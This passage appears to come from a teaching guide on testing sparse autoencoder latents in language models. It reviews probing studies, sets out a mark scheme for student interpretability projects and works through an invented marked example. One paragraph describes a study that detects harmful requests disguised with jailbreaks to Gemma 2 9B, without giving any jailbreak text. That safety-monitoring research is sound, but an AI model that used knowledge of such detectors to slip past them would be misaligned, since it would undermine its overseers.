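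For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 128 latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether a researcher who picks the best method for each task on validation data would get better results on new data if SAE classifiers were among the options. With plenty of data, the researcher would pick the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would get slightly worse. They had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, but found no average improvement with scarce training data (as few as two examples), classes of unequal size, or wrong labels.

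The SAE classifiers also did worse than probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. The eight latents that best separated the classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living room latent improved the results on the changed texts. A latent can therefore separate a student's two groups of sentences for reasons unrelated to the concept.

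In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to see which method would generalise. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lost some of the relevant information.

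Smith and colleagues said that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. But other groups had found similar weaknesses in probing, steering and removing knowledge, and clear successes against good baselines were rare. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it.

Smith and colleagues also said that SAEs weren't useless, and recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. In their own project, SAE latents had exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, that a probe could have learned instead of harmfulness. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset problems with simpler methods. Nine months later the team released Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that others would find it useful, which is consistent with having found better research to do themselves. The new suite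 used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had called an optimistic sign, and further trained base dictionaries on chat data, as they had recommended.

The newer replies mostly try to improve the training. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." so that the SAE could rely less on words that usually occur together. On the eight tasks with changed test texts, this raised the average score by 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B and 1.5% for Pythia 160M, but probes on the original activations still did better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction loss, a standard measure of progress, may not make an SAE more useful, which was also SAEBench's main finding.

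Two marking rules follow from the probing results. First, a student who claims that a latent detects a concept should compare it with a linear probe that was trained on other sentences and tested on the same sentences as the latent. Students shouldn't lose marks if the probe does better, as it often will, because it was trained on labelled examples and the SAE wasn't. Second, the sentences a student used to find a latent can't also be used to test it.

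### Removing the latent

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports the most favorable test results for SAEs. Liu and Deng multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes, then checked whether the top tokens clearly belonged together. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of latents passed, averaged over layers.

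They then set flagged latents to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the score of each latent's top token. As a control, they removed an unflagged latent of similar size that was active at the same layer and position. Depending on the layer, the flagged latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. A change of 0.8 alters the token's odds by a factor of 2.2.

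This is good evidence that some latents do what their weights suggest, but Liu and Deng chose the favourable cases. Each flagged latent already pointed at the token whose score they measured, and they tested it on the text where it was most active. A student can't learn from this result what the other three quarters of the latents do.

For full marks on an intervention, students should write down which output they expect to change and in which direction, remove the latent on ordinary prompts as well as the one that activates it most strongly, and repeat the test with a control latent of similar size. Without the control, they can't tell a specific effect from the damage that any change of that size would do.

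### A mark scheme and the suites that support it

The scheme below gives 20 marks. It rewards the quality of the tests, so a student whose label fails can still do well.

| Check | Marks | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that should activate the latent, written in advance | 3 | Any suite with downloadable weights or live inference |
| A random sample of all the texts that activate it | 3 | Any suite with downloadable weights |
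| Near misses that should not activate it | 3 | Any suite with downloadable weights or live inference |
| Removing the latent, with a control | 4 | GPT-2 small and the smaller Gemma models locally; Llama Scope through NDIF |
| Random directions or a linear probe | 3 | Any model whose activations students can get; not in a browser alone |
| A second dictionary | 2 | Depends on the suite, see below |
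| A conclusion that fits the evidence | 2 | Everywhere |

The random sample is included because dashboards mostly show strong activations. Smith and colleagues note that weak ones often don't seem interpretable, so the teacher should say beforehand whether a label has to cover them. With Bloom's ReLU dictionaries, the sample should include only activations above the agreed cut-off.

For the second dictionary on GPT-2 small, students can pair Bloom's layer 8 with OpenAI's layer 7, since both decompose the same vector. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so two of its dictionaries for the same layer may agree more than independent ones would. For Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka set is a better source for the second dictionary. In Gemma Scope 2, students should use the extra copies with different seeds. The base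 and instruction-tuned versions aren't independent because one started as a copy of the other.

Llama Scope users can check against EleutherAI's residual-stream dictionaries, but only at layers 23 and 29. Qwen-Scope has two sparsity levels per layer, and comparing them is a weaker check. A class using Qwen-Scope can move these two marks to the near misses.

### A marked example

In an invented example, a student picks a latent from the 16K Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The top 20 texts on its dashboard all resemble "the court held that" or "the judge ruled that", and the latent activates most strongly on "that". The student labels it "announcements of court rulings", which is a common mistake.

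| Check | What the student did and found | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Advance sentences | Wrote ten about court rulings before running anything; the latent fired on nine | 3 of 3 |
| Random sample | Read 20 activating texts of all strengths; three were about courts | 3 of 3 |
| Near misses | Five about courts without a ruling: none fired. Five like "The dentist said that the tooth had to go": all fired | 2 of 3 |
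| Removal | The model became less likely to start a new clause after "that"; no control latent | 2 of 4 |
| Probe | Trained on 60 other sentences, it got 19 of the 20 test sentences right; the latent got 14 | 3 of 3 |
| Second dictionary | Found a similar latent in the same layer and width of Gemma Scope at another L0 | 1 of 2 |
| Conclusion | "In this dictionary, the latent marks reported statements and is strongest in legal text. My first label was wrong." | 2 of 2 |

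The total is 16 out of 20. The advance sentences alone would have misled the student, because every sentence about a ruling also reports a statement. The random sample exposed the error, since only three of its 20 texts were about courts. The true share is plausibly between 3% and 38%, so the original label covers a minority of what the latent does. In a sorting test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, the label would score about 57%, because it fits 15% of the activating texts and correctly excludes nearly all the non-activating ones. If the student had drawn the activating texts only from the top of the dashboard, the label would have scored close to 100%.

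The near misses lost a mark because none of them used "that" in another role, as in "the court that burned down". The latent might fire on almost any "that", so the revised label may still be too narrow. The removal lost two marks because it had no control. The second dictionary earned only one mark because it probably started from the same random weights as the first.

A classmate who submits the same 20 dashboard texts gets no marks for concluding that Gemma represents court rulings with this latent. The narrower conclusion that the latent's strongest activations come from reports of court rulings earns two marks, because it is true and fits the evidence.
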